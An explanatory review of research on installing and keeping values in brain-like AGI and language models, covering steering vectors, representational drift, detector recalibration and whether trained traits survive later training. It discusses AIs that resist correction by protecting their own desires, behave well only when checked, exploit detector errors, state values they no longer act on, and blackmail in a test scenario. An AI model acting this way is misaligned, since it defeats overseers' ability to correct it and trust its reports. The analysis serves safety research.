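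It isn't clear that these edits changed the network's goals. A channel that tracks cheese is more like a belief about where the cheese is than a goal, and raising one of its activations may have worked by making that belief false. The researchers also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting it made the network seek cheese much less, often as if the maze contained none, but adding it had no effect. A value edit has to make a concept more attractive, and no edit in the maze experiment clearly did that for cheese. Adding another vector did draw the network towards the top right corner, but subtracting that vector didn't make the network avoid the corner.

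Later work applied the same technique, called steering, to language models. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that it works best for traits that affect the overall structure and style of a text, and worst for styles that are unusual or appear only in particular places. This could be a problem for a concept such as honesty, which may matter at only one step of a long plan.

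### Controlling a trait while the network learns

An AGI keeps learning after an edit, so experiments that control a concept during training are more relevant than ones that change a finished network. Many of these training experiments use persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a difference of means for a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can obtain one automatically from a written description of the trait.

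Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait during training, which can stop a model from learning the trait. Suppose training would normally move a model from 0 towards 3 along the "evil" direction. If researchers add 5 during training, the model's own level moves towards −2 instead, because −2 plus 5 is 3. When they later remove the vector, the model is less evil than ordinary training would have made it.

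Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found this reversal in a 7-billion-parameter model. Training pushed the activations further in the evil direction without the vector, but pushed them back when the vector was added. Cancelling the push back weakened the protection but didn't remove it, so the reversal is only part of the explanation. Preventative steering cut the model's evil score from 91.7 to 33.3 out of 100 on strongly evil training data, and from 34.3 to 1.3 on milder data. A random vector of the same length barely helped.

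The protection also interfered with harmless learning. When all the evil answers were in capital letters, an unprotected model wrote 99.4 percent of its text in capitals, while a protected one wrote 50.8 percent. Stronger steering prevented nearly all the evil answers, but it also kept the model from learning to write in capitals.

This result suggests that if engineers tried to install a good motive by adding its pattern to an AGI's activations throughout training, the AGI might learn less of the motive and lack it once they stopped adding the pattern. A brain-like AGI would learn its desires by temporal-difference learning, though, so the effect might not occur in one.

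Steering with a trait's direction can also affect behaviour that seems unrelated to the trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on made-up facts while steering with a "hallucination" vector. They then measured how often each model complied with a standard set of harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful compliance without steering | Harmful compliance with the strongest steering | Hallucination score with the strongest steering |
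|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector changed how often the models refused much more than it changed the trait it was named after. Training on the made-up facts had apparently weakened refusal, and the steering mostly reversed this. A vector for flattery had smaller and less predictable side effects. On Llama, it raised compliance with the same harmful requests from 8.2 to 11.9 percent, while the score on another safety test improved. Scores for general knowledge and coherence stayed about the same, so an engineer who checked only those would have missed these changes. Each result comes from a single training run.

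Concept ablation works the other way round, by removing a direction while the model trains. If u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activation, the model continues with

h′ = h − (h · u)u

For example, if h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). Training can still change everything except the removed component.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, applied this approach to a known problem: training a model on bad advice about one subject makes it harmful on unrelated subjects. Before this training, Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter model read the same text twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one. The differences in its activations gave a small set of directions, which were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout training on bad advice reduced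 broadly harmful answers from 27.7 percent to 0, while removing random directions had no effect.

Adding the pattern to a model that had never had the bad training made it give harmful answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. This is better causal evidence than the cheese vector, because both adding and removing the pattern changed the behaviour. It also supports the idea that a network can contain a usable concept before anyone tries to attach behaviour to it. But timing mattered, since three attempts to edit the model's weights after the bad training failed to remove the harmful tendency.

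Ablation also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that a method that prevents all learning would also prevent broad misalignment, so a fair test needs something the model is supposed to learn. In one of their nine tests, they trained a model on dangerous sports advice in French and wanted it to learn the French but not to give dangerous advice. On average, concept ablation offered a worse trade-off than preventative steering. The methods that suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly often suppressed more of the wanted one too.

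## Can the concept be found again after the network has kept learning?

Engineers fit a detector to the network at one point in time, but a brain-like AGI would keep changing that network as it learned. Even if it still thought about human flourishing exactly as before, the pattern that represents the thought could gradually shift to other units while the detector kept reading the old ones. Neuroscientists call this shift representational drift.

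Suppose the detector's direction d and the concept's direction u both have length 1 and coincide on the day of fitting. If the concept then turns through an angle θ, a thought that contains it with strength a gives an output of

s = a (d · u) = a cos θ

When the concept's direction in the network is 15 degrees away from the detector's, the detector still picks up 97 percent of the signal. At 60 degrees it picks up half, and at 90 degrees none. Beyond 90 degrees its output is negative, so a concept reward would punish the AGI for thinking about flourishing.

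Other concepts can move too. Suppose "looking prosperous" starts at a right angle to flourishing, and both rotate by the same angle θ, which brings "looking prosperous" closer to the detector's direction. The detector's output for "looking prosperous" is then sin θ. At 45 degrees the detector gives the same output for both concepts, and at 60 degrees it gives 0.87 for "looking prosperous" and 0.5 for flourishing.

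That is an unlucky case, because random directions in a large network are usually nearly perpendicular. In a layer with 1,000 units, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. Even among a million concepts placed at random, the one nearest to the detector would have a cosine of about 4.86/√1,000 = 0.15. Flourishing would remain the strongest trigger until its direction had turned about 81 degrees. After that, some unrelated concept would trigger the most reward. Byrnes mentions this as one way the plan could go wrong, with the frozen detector pointing at something senseless and the AGI filling the galaxy with paperclips.

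### Has the concept moved or changed?

Engineers can look for a concept that has moved within the network, but a change in the concept's meaning is a different problem. To tell the two apart, they could show the AGI the same labelled clips before and after a period of learning. If the old detector fails afterwards but a newly fitted one correctly sorts clips it wasn't fitted to, the concept has probably just moved. If no new detector works, the AGI may no longer make that distinction. The test is imperfect because a detector for a slightly different concept might sort the same clips equally well.

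A network's activity can also change when the network itself has not. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, had 14 adults look freely at the same pictures in six sessions over two to four weeks. Where they looked in each picture gradually changed. When the researchers brightened those parts and fed the pictures to an artificial vision network with fixed weights, its activations also drifted apart. An AGI might likewise attend to different things each time engineers replayed the same clip.

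### Drift in mice

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues followed individual neurons in the parietal cortex for a month in mice that had already mastered a task (*Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, 2017). The mice ran down a virtual corridor, saw a white or a black wall, and turned left or right for a reward. On a given day, the activity of about 29 percent of active neurons indicated which kind of trial it was. Only about 2 percent of neurons were informative on every day that the researchers could identify them, yet the mice kept performing well. The mice seemed to need the parietal cortex for the task, because switching it off in other mice cut their success from about 85 percent to just above chance.

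Most of the neurons that changed either gained or lost a preference for one kind of trial, and fewer than 5 percent switched to preferring the opposite kind. A decoder fitted on one day therefore became less accurate over the following weeks but still did better than chance.

When the mice learned a new wall pattern, the neurons that responded to it were more likely than a random sample to have responded to the familiar patterns within the previous ten days. If an AGI reused its units like this, an old detector for flourishing might come to respond to related concepts, such as wealth or prestige. Engineers would find that error harder to spot than a response to something unrelated, such as paperclips.

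Neural patterns for smells also drift. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, tracked 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days. The pattern for a smell turned by 1.0 to 1.3 degrees a day, depending on how it was estimated, and a classifier fitted on the first day was close to chance by the last. At those rates a direction turns 32 to 42 degrees in 32 days, which by the formula above should leave at least 74 percent of the signal. The classifier probably did worse because responses also vary from one sniff to the next, and because the patterns for different smells moved relative to one another. The cosine formula leaves out both effects, so it gives a best case.

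Mice that had received shocks along with one smell kept trying to escape from it, but the neural pattern for that smell drifted about as fast as those for neutral smells. This is discouraging for a value edit, since it suggests that a high valence won't stop a concept from drifting. Daily exposure to a smell did slow the drift, to 0.4 degrees a day compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar smells, but the rate rose to 1.0 once the exposure stopped.

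The largest of these studies is more encouraging. In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) imaged more than 110,000 neurons in six mice over 47 days as the mice went round a figure-eight maze. The activity patterns for the same places had an average correlation of only 0.334 between sessions. The correlation rose to 0.979 when the researchers aligned one session's activity with another's using the single best-fitting rotation (with reflection allowed). The neurons had changed what they responded to, but the relations between the patterns for different places had hardly changed. Four regions of the cortex also tended to drift more or less than usual at the same times.

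A rotation of so many neurons can fit almost anything to some extent. When the researchers scrambled the data, the best rotation still reached a correlation of 0.497. The correlation on the unscrambled data is far higher, but an engineer would also want to know whether the rotation correctly moves a concept that wasn't used to fit it.

Schoonover and colleagues found that the relations between the brain's responses to different smells did change. This may be because the smells in their experiment were chemically unlike one another, whereas places along a track have neighbours. Flourishing is closely related to health, friendship and many other concepts, so it might behave more like a place than a smell, but nobody has tested this.

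The choice of test also affects how much drift researchers see. *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex* reports that a neuron can keep stable tuning properties while its response to natural scenes changes. Responses to simple stimuli can drift too. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* found that neurons' preferences for the orientation of moving stripes drifted over a month. An AGI's concept of a red square might stay stable while its concept of flourishing drifted, so engineers would have to test the concept they cared about.

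### How a readout can keep up

A brain region that takes its input from a drifting region is in the same position as an engineer with an old detector. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) used data from Driscoll and colleagues to work out how much such a readout would have to change. For decoding a mouse's position, speed and heading, a single decoder fitted to several days did worse than a separate one for each day, but better than it would have if the drift were random. Changing the decoder's weights by about 12 to 25 percent between sessions was enough to match the separate decoders.

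A simulated readout that adjusted its weights after each error kept up over several days. But calculating the error requires the right answer, in this case the mouse's true position. For flourishing, the right answers exist only where people have supplied labels.

A readout can also adapt without correct answers to train on, based on which neurons fire together. In the model in *Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability*, an output neuron keeps tracking a memory as the group of neurons that encodes it changes, by weakening its connections from neurons that leave the group and strengthening those from neurons that join.

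Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, studied the limits of this approach with simulated neurons that each prefer a certain angle. Their decoder starts with the neurons' correct preferred angles and afterwards receives only their activity. It stays accurate long after a fixed decoder falls to chance, but each day's estimate builds on the last, so mistakes can accumulate. Larger populations help, partly because the number of pairs of neurons to compare grows with the square of the population size.

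If every neuron's preferred angle turned by 40 degrees, the same neurons would still fire together, so a decoder that relied only on co-activity would miss the turn. Micou and O'Leary's decoder solves this by assuming that today's angles are close to yesterday's. An engineer who tracked the concept of flourishing by its relations to other concepts would have to make a similar assumption, which becomes riskier the longer the AGI learns between checks.

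They also found that sudden jumps in a few neurons are easier to follow than small shifts in all of them, because small shifts look like noise. They attributed about 74 percent of the changes in Driscoll and colleagues' parietal data to jumps.

### Brain implants that need recalibrating

Some people with paralysis use implanted electrodes to control a computer cursor, but the decoders that translate their brain activity into cursor movement quickly become less accurate. Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, analysed 73 sessions from one participant over five years. Decoders fitted within the same session typically differed by 41 degrees (a cosine of 0.75), and decoders fitted one to two weeks apart by 71 degrees (0.33). Some of this change comes from electrodes that move or deteriorate, which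 an AGI wouldn't have.

The usual remedy is a calibration exercise, in which the user steers a cursor towards targets the researchers have chosen. Wilson and colleagues compared ways to avoid this exercise. One method finds the rotation that best lines up the old and new activity. Their own method infers from the cursor's path which target the user was probably heading for, then refits the decoder to those inferences, giving more weight to the ones with higher confidence.

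When applied to two sessions, these methods did about equally well, but all of them failed if the sessions were too far apart. They therefore have to run repeatedly, each time starting from the last result. In simulations covering two months, the rotation method accumulated errors until it failed, while the guessing method continued to work. The participant then used the guessing method for a month without supervised retraining. *Implanted cortical neuroprosthetics for speech and movement restoration*, a review, describes how continuous recalibration kept a handwriting decoder more than 90 percent accurate for over a year.

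Guessing the target works here because the user is trying to help. Someone who sees the cursor moving the wrong way will steer it back, so its path reveals the target even when the decoder is poor. Engineers could also guess from an AGI's words and actions when it was thinking about flourishing, and refit the detector to those guesses. But they would be relying on the AGI to be sincere, and if the old detector had already shaped its behaviour, the guesses could confirm the detector's mistakes.

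A decoder can also last for months and then fail. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* (Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues, 2024) describes a participant whose decoder was left unchanged for 142 days. The cursor's direction was off by an average of 27 degrees for about three months, and by 88 degrees in later sessions, which is little better than moving at random. The paper also presents a measure of how far the recent distribution of neural activity had moved from a period when control was good. The measure uses no information about what the participants intended, yet it correlated with the error at 0.93 for this participant and 0.72 for another. Engineers could use a similar measure to decide when to refit a detector, though it might also rise whenever the AGI took up a new subject.

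### What is different about an artificial network

An engineer has several advantages over a neuroscientist. They can record every unit, keep a copy of the network from any day, and show the old and new versions exactly the same clip. In an ordinary artificial network, they can also stop drift completely by freezing the weights. (A closer copy of the brain might drift anyway. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* reproduces several of the changes seen in mice with a model in which only the neurons' excitability varies.)

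Freezing isn't much use for an AGI that has to keep learning, and learning causes drift in artificial networks too. Micou and O'Leary note that a network trained on a continual stream of data can lose what it learned from examples that haven't appeared for a long time. Drift may also continue after performance has levelled off. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* cites Ratzon and colleagues, who argue that continually trained networks slowly reorganise towards sparser representations while doing their task equally well.

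Prasad and colleagues' factuality probes still worked after the language model's training, which is encouraging, but that training was short and had a narrow purpose. A brain-like AGI might learn whole new sciences between checks.

### Following the concept

The most direct remedy is to have people label new material on a schedule and fit a new detector each time. Errors then can't build up from one round to the next, and labellers can include situations the AGI has only recently learned about. Byrnes suggests something like this, saying the AGI may need to return to labelled videos from time to time.

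Engineers could save most of that labour with anchors, a set of clips that people label once. Each time the network changes, a program replays the clips, records the new activations and refits the detector. The anchors should include awkward cases, such as the lecture about flourishing in an empty hall, because the new detector could otherwise pick up a confound that the old one had avoided. The AGI might also start recognising the clips, and the detector could then learn to respond to "one of those test videos". Engineers would need to replace some of the clips regularly and keep others hidden until the final check.

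Alignment doesn't need labels at all. Engineers show the old and new versions of the network the same examples x₁, x₂ and so on, and look for the rotation Q that minimises

Σ ‖Q z_old(xᵢ) − z_new(xᵢ)‖²

Here z_old and z_new are the activations before and after the further learning. The new detector is Qd. In the earlier example, where every concept turned by 60 degrees, Q would turn the detector by 60 degrees too, and the signal from flourishing would return to full strength. If flourishing had moved relative to the other concepts, Q would point the detector in the wrong direction.

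Repeated alignment accumulates errors, as it did in the implant simulations. Suppose each weekly alignment is off by 3 degrees in a random direction. In a large network, the errors would add up to about 21 degrees after a year, which would leave 93 percent of the signal. If they all pointed the same way, the detector would be useless in 30 weeks. Engineers could avoid the build-up by always aligning with the first version of the network, but the current version would become less and less like it. It seems sensible to combine the methods by aligning frequently and occasionally correcting the result with labelled anchors.

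The remaining option is to stop the concept from moving. Engineers could add a penalty to the AGI's training whenever the detector's output on the anchors changed:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × average of (s_new(xᵢ) − s_old(xᵢ))²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Micou and O'Leary mention penalties of this kind, along with methods that confine new learning to directions that earlier learning doesn't use. A gentler approach would be to show the AGI examples of flourishing every day, since daily exposure to smells cut the drift in neural responses to them by more than half.

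But a penalty constrains the network only on the anchors, so the AGI could keep the old pattern for those clips and use a new one when making plans. A strong penalty could also interfere with useful learning, much as preventative steering kept a language model from learning to write in capitals. And if the AGI discovered that its old idea of flourishing was mistaken, the penalty would discourage it from correcting the mistake.

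### The cost of stopping to look

Byrnes doubts that repeatedly re-examining an AGI would be practical. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, he asks whether engineers would have to keep pausing the AGI to analyse its constantly changing world model, and whether a more careless firm that let its AGI run at full speed would then overtake them. He adds that the world model may have millions of entries, some as hard to describe as the habits of a charismatic salesperson. Byrnes supports interpretability research as one part of a plan, but he disputes the belief that it makes safety easy.

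The objection is strongest against a plan to understand the whole world model. Engineers who want to follow one concept, or a dozen, have much less to do. How much they would slow the AGI depends on how fast the concept moves and how long each refitting takes. The rows below assume they refit whenever the concept has turned by 15 degrees. The first row uses the higher of the two estimates for smells in mice, and the others assume an AGI whose concepts drift 10 or 100 times as fast.

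| Drift per day | Time between refittings | Share of time running if each pause lasts a day | Share of time running if each pause lasts a minute | Drift during a day's work on a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3° | 11.5 days | 92% | Over 99.9% | 1.3° |
| 13° | 28 hours | 54% | 99.9% | 13° |
| 130° | 2.8 hours | 10% | 99.4% | 130° |

The last column covers the case where engineers copy the AGI and fit the new detector to the copy while the original keeps learning. This works well at the mouse's rate, because the detector is only 1.3 degrees out of date when it is ready. At 100 times that rate, the detector would be useless by the time engineers installed it.

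Byrnes's objection therefore applies most strongly to scheduled relabelling, since people can't label and check new material in a minute. Replaying anchors and computing a rotation could be automatic, and would add little delay unless drift were extremely fast. A penalty requires no pauses, but it could constantly slow the AGI's learning by an unknown amount, which would also help a careless rival.

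If a careful firm ran 100,000 AGIs at once, as Byrnes imagines a rival doing, and each copy learned different things, every copy would need its own detector. At the mouse's rate of drift, if each refitting took one person a day, the firm would need about 8,700 people working every day. With automatic replay, one set of labelled clips would be enough for all the copies, though each copy would have to process them.

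Automation weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. A program can confirm that a new detector sorts the anchors correctly, but people have to think of the confounds that the anchors don't cover, and an AGI that keeps learning will keep producing new confounds. A firm could have people examine a random sample of the copies closely and leave the rest to the program. This would be much cheaper, but it could easily miss a detector that had gone wrong in only a few copies.

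## Will later reinforcement learning overwrite the value?

Even if engineers can still find the concept, the AGI may have stopped valuing it. After a value edit, the learning algorithm keeps moving every valence, including the edited one, towards the reward that actually arrives. If the reward code gives no reward for flourishing, the algorithm will undo the edit.

Suppose engineers give flourishing a valence of 10 and the learning rate is 0.01. If a thought about flourishing brings no reward and the next thought has a valence of 0, the temporal-difference rule multiplies the valence by 0.99 each time:

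10 × 0.99²³⁰ ≈ 1

So 230 such thoughts remove nine tenths of the edit. Writing a bigger number hardly helps, because each update removes the same fraction of what remains. A value that starts at 100 instead of 10 takes only 229 more updates to decay to the same level.

The decay is slower if the AGI keeps the concept in mind, because the next thought then has a high valence too. If γ = 0.99 and every following thought also involves flourishing, each update multiplies the valence by 1 − 0.01 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.9999, and the decay takes about a hundred times as long. But most of this protection disappears if the AGI even occasionally thinks about something else.

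| Chance that the next thought also involves flourishing | Updates until the valence falls from 10 to 1 | Time at 0.3 seconds a thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 229 | 1.1 minutes |
| 50% | 455 | 2.3 minutes |
| 90% | 2,111 | 11 minutes |
| 100% | 23,025 | 1.9 hours |

Only thoughts about flourishing count toward these times. A lower learning rate would lengthen all the times, but it would also slow the AGI's learning of every other desire.

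Animals lose learned desires in a similar way. In the comments on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes gives the example of a mouse that has learned to associate a smell with cheese. If cheese stops following the smell, the mouse soon unlearns the association, a process psychologists call extinction. An edited valence is subject to extinction from the start, because no reward ever followed it.

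A concept reward prevents the decay by continually rewarding thoughts of the concept. If γ = 0.99 and flourishing stays in mind, a reward of 0.1 per thought holds the valence at 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, and would bring it back to 10 if something lowered it. The same process reinforces the detector's mistakes. If the detector outputs 0.15 when the AGI imagines a staged photograph of smiling villagers, the valence of that thought moves towards 15, and the AGI comes to prefer staged photographs to flourishing. Engineers making a value edit rely on the detector once, when they choose where to write the valence, whereas an AGI with a concept reward keeps learning which thoughts trigger the detector most strongly.

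### When a habit outranks its purpose

Byrnes hoped that flourishing would keep a higher valence than the habits that serve it, because a means ends up with less valence than its end. This holds only while the valence of flourishing is stable. Suppose flourishing starts with a valence of 10, keeping a to-do list leads to flourishing and starts at 9, and γ = 0.9. If the valence of flourishing decays and the algorithm updates both equally often, the valence of the list falls too, but with a delay, so it exceeds that of flourishing after about a dozen updates. After 230 updates, flourishing is at 1.0 and the list is at 3.0.

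Engineers could hold the valence of flourishing at 10, but a habit that leads to flourishing can still end up with a higher valence if it also brings a reward r of its own. With γ = 0.9, the habit's valence moves towards r + 0.9 × 10, which exceeds 10 when r is greater than 1. With γ = 0.99, r only has to exceed 0.1. For example, if programmers reward curiosity to make the AGI a better scientist, running experiments will gain valence both from leading to flourishing and from being interesting.

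### Too much updating and too little

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) places the value edit on a scale of how far learning shapes an AGI's desires. At one end, learning continues until the desires closely match the reward function, and the AGI exploits whatever the programmers got wrong. At the other end, engineers install a desire and then block or limit further changes. Byrnes used to think the edit was unrelated to his main interest, the design of reward functions, but now sees a continuum between them.

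Too much updating at least makes the AGI's motives easier to reason about in advance. People can read the reward function and work out which strategies would score highly, although they can't foresee strategies that depend on technology nobody has invented. If updating stops early, the AGI's desires depend on what it happened to learn first, which might depend on the order of its training or even on its random initial settings. Byrnes considers this path-dependence a minor problem, and it matters less when engineers have chosen the main desire. He worries more that the AGI will have to extend a loose concept to situations unlike any it learned from, with no reward to guide it.

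A commenter suggested that an AGI might need something like an upbringing, in which people teach it good values before it becomes too capable. Byrnes replied that no upbringing would make up for a bad reward function. He cited identical twins, whose personalities are about equally similar whether they grow up together or in different families in the same country. He takes this as evidence that people keep learning from their own rewards and that early lessons mostly fade. If a brain-like AGI learned this way, values taught through a careful upbringing might not last much better than values set by an edit. The AGI would also end up in the real world, where it would keep learning in ways that programmers can't control.

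Another commenter pointed out that the idea of a scale wrongly suggests a safe middle, because an AGI can have both problems at once. Its desires might have changed enough that it exploits a detector's errors in familiar situations, while still giving it no good way to judge unfamiliar ones.

### Freezing, capping and choosing when to update

The simplest remedy is to set the learning rate for desires to zero and let the AGI keep learning about the world. The valence of flourishing then stays at 10, but no new habit can gain a valence of its own. If the AGI learned to use a new laboratory instrument, it would have to work out each time why using it serves flourishing. Byrnes thinks the AGI might lose only some of its ability, depending on how much it relies on planning rather than habit. A complete freeze also can't begin immediately after the edit, because Byrnes's plan needs further updates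 to let old desires fade and useful habits form.

He considers a cap more realistic. Updates would continue, but the code would stop flourishing from fading and any other desire from becoming comparably strong. Suppose flourishing has a valence of 10 and the code keeps all other valences between −1 and 1. If a plan's score is a weighted average, a plan that doesn't involve flourishing scores at most 1. A plan that gives flourishing a weight of w scores at least

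10w − (1 − w)

This exceeds 1 whenever w is more than about 0.18, so rival desires can't outweigh a plan in which flourishing is prominent. They can still outweigh a useful plan that the AGI barely associates with flourishing, such as repairing a sewer. The code also has to identify which pattern to exempt from the cap. If the concept drifted to other units and the exemption wasn't updated, the cap would lower the valence of flourishing to 1.

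A third possibility is to allow updates only under certain conditions. Byrnes thinks human compassion works partly this way, because the brain's detector for other people learns only while they are physically present. People's desires keep changing, but this detector, which supplies part of their reward, changes only when there is good evidence to learn from.

Engineers could similarly train a thought assessor for dishonesty only on cases that people had checked. Suppose people catch one in 100 of the AGI's lies. If the assessor treated the other 99 as honest statements, it would learn to output about 0.01 when the AGI lies. If it learned only from thoroughly checked cases, its output for a lie would stay near 1. But an AGI that could recognise when it was being checked might behave well at those times, so the assessor would get few examples of the dishonesty it most needed to detect.

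But compassion may not restrain everyone. One commenter on Byrnes's thought experiment about the distant aliens expected at least 1 to 5 percent of people to keep pressing the button, and thought people behave well largely because they depend on one another and fear getting caught. Byrnes agreed, but said he only needs some people to have compassion that works this way to prove it is possible.

All these remedies are more selective than ordinary early stopping, in which engineers end training before a model starts to fit the noise in its data. Early stopping works when the true pattern is simple and the model learns it first. Wentworth suggested in 2020 that human values might likewise be a simpler target than the details of how people collected the training data.

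Byrnes doubts that the desire people want an AGI to have is simpler than similar but bad desires. If the AGI first learns "don't get caught misleading people", as he expects, stopping training early would preserve the wrong desire. Testing the AGI on new situations wouldn't reveal when to stop if the reward code only penalises the lies that people catch. Other standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights, also favour simple patterns whether or not people want them.

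### When an AGI protects its own desires

The AGI itself might also limit the updates. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. His brain would probably reward smoking, but it can't learn to want cigarettes if he never smokes. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". An AGI that valued flourishing could similarly avoid an absorbing game that might distract it from people's welfare. It could also do things that people can't, such as lowering its own learning rate, building a successor with different update code, or inspecting each change to its desires and undoing the ones it disliked.

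If the engineers attached the valence to the right concept, the AGI would help them by trying to stop the decay. It would need to understand its own learning algorithm and act quickly, perhaps within minutes at the rates in the table. If they attached the valence to the appearance of flourishing, the AGI would use the same abilities to prevent them from correcting the mistake. An AGI that started protecting its desires before the edit would preserve whatever desires it had picked up in training.

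Some desires give an agent no reason to protect them. A commenter gave the example of someone whose quickest route to work goes through a smelly passage. The person will happily wear a mask that blocks the smell, because disliking a smell is no reason to keep noticing it. An AGI might dislike misleading people in the same way, so that it found each lie unattractive but didn't object to a plan that removed the dislike. An AGI that wanted people to flourish in the next century would have a reason to protect that desire, because it would do less to bring that future about if it lost the desire.

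Engineers choosing a target therefore face a tradeoff. An AGI that wants a certain future will tend to protect that desire, even if the desire is slightly wrong. An AGI that cares only about how it is behaving at the moment may be easier to correct, but it may also lose its good motives more easily. The commenter expected highly capable agents to treat momentary dislikes as obstacles to get around, and doubted that they would accept changes to their desires as readily as people do, because most people don't pursue their goals single-mindedly enough to think of protecting them.

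### Have trained traits survived in language models?

Researchers have tested whether later training removes traits from language models. These models have no separate value function to edit, so researchers usually instill a trait by training the model with documents, example answers or rewards. They then train the model on something else and measure how much of the trait remains.

Later training can strengthen or weaken a trait that nobody is trying to change. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits in a population:

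change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + average of ω × Δs

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. The covariance is positive if training favours answers with the trait. For example, suppose half of a model's answers are honest. If one step multiplies the probability of honest answers by 0.98 and that of dishonest ones by 1.02, the covariance is −0.01, and the honest share falls from 50 to 49 percent. The last term accounts for changes in the score of the same answer after the step, for instance if the network's internal representation of a concept has shifted.

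Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. Agreement was not itself rewarded, but it had usually led to reward. By the same reasoning, an AGI could lose its concern for flourishing if it received more reward whenever it ignored people's welfare.

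Traits last best when later rewards support them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic models on documents about the company's written principles and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one test, this training reduced how often a model blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario from 65 to 19 percent. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. But that reinforcement learning rewarded much the same conduct as the documents encouraged, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent cheating in an environment that encourages it.

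Results are mixed when later training rewards something unrelated to the value. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared three models similar in size to its reasoning model o4-mini. One was trained on 340 million tokens (word fragments) of text about AIs that behave well, one on the same amount about AIs that behave badly, and one on neither. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning. Afterwards they still differed on questions that closely resembled the documents about AIs, but their average scores on tests of autonomous behaviour did not differ significantly. In a more encouraging 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under later training for ability.

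A small amount of conflicting training can overturn a motive. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about dispatching trading ships according to a fictional charter. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, one model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13 percent. The model could still recite the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

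Baines and colleagues also trained a different model with reinforcement learning instead of example answers, again using cases where both motives led to the same choice. When that model answered without reasoning first, its advantage over a model that had never read about the charter shrank from 34 percentage points to 8. When it reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose profit anyway. An AGI might therefore still give engineers the right answer about its values after it had stopped acting on them.

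More practice might make a value harder to remove. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that counts its rewards for completing its task and for following a rule of conduct, then chooses between the two in proportion to those counts. Suppose it has 900 rewards for conduct and 100 for the task, so it chooses the task over the rule 10 percent of the time. If it then trains in an environment that rewards only the task, it needs 800 more rewards before it chooses the task half the time. An agent with ten times as much experience at the start would need 8,000. But the first agent needs only 125 to start breaking the rule 20 percent of the time.

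Long practice protects a value less if the agent forgets. If it remembers only its last 1,000 rewards, about 444 task rewards bring it to the halfway point, however long the earlier training lasted. A temporal-difference learner with a fixed learning rate also forgets. At a rate of 0.01, experiences more than a few hundred updates old have little influence on a valence, so extra practice before then would do little to protect it. Brennan and colleagues compare learned conduct with a fixed prohibition, which later experience can't remove. Such a prohibition lasts even if it is mistaken, which is also the drawback of freezing an AGI's desires.

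Traits trained by reinforcement learning may also limit the damage from later harmful training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, then trained it to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of alignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without the reinforcement learning. On one of two health tests, however, its medical answers got worse by almost as much as the other model's. The comparison can't show whether the protection came from the beneficial traits or from reinforcement learning in general. The harmful training also used example answers rather than rewards.

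The hardest test rewards a model for breaking the rules it was trained to follow. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports such a test. gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, was first trained to follow rules that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation, then rewarded for answering harmful requests written in a particular style. After 60 steps, the models trained on the rules gave harmful answers to 60 percent of such requests, compared with 82 percent for the original model after the same rewards. After 120 steps there was little difference. Rewarding the model for following the rules on some of the other requests slowed the change, but the rate of harmful answers still reached 65 percent. A model trained without the rule against harm resisted the change about as well, so that rule may have contributed little.

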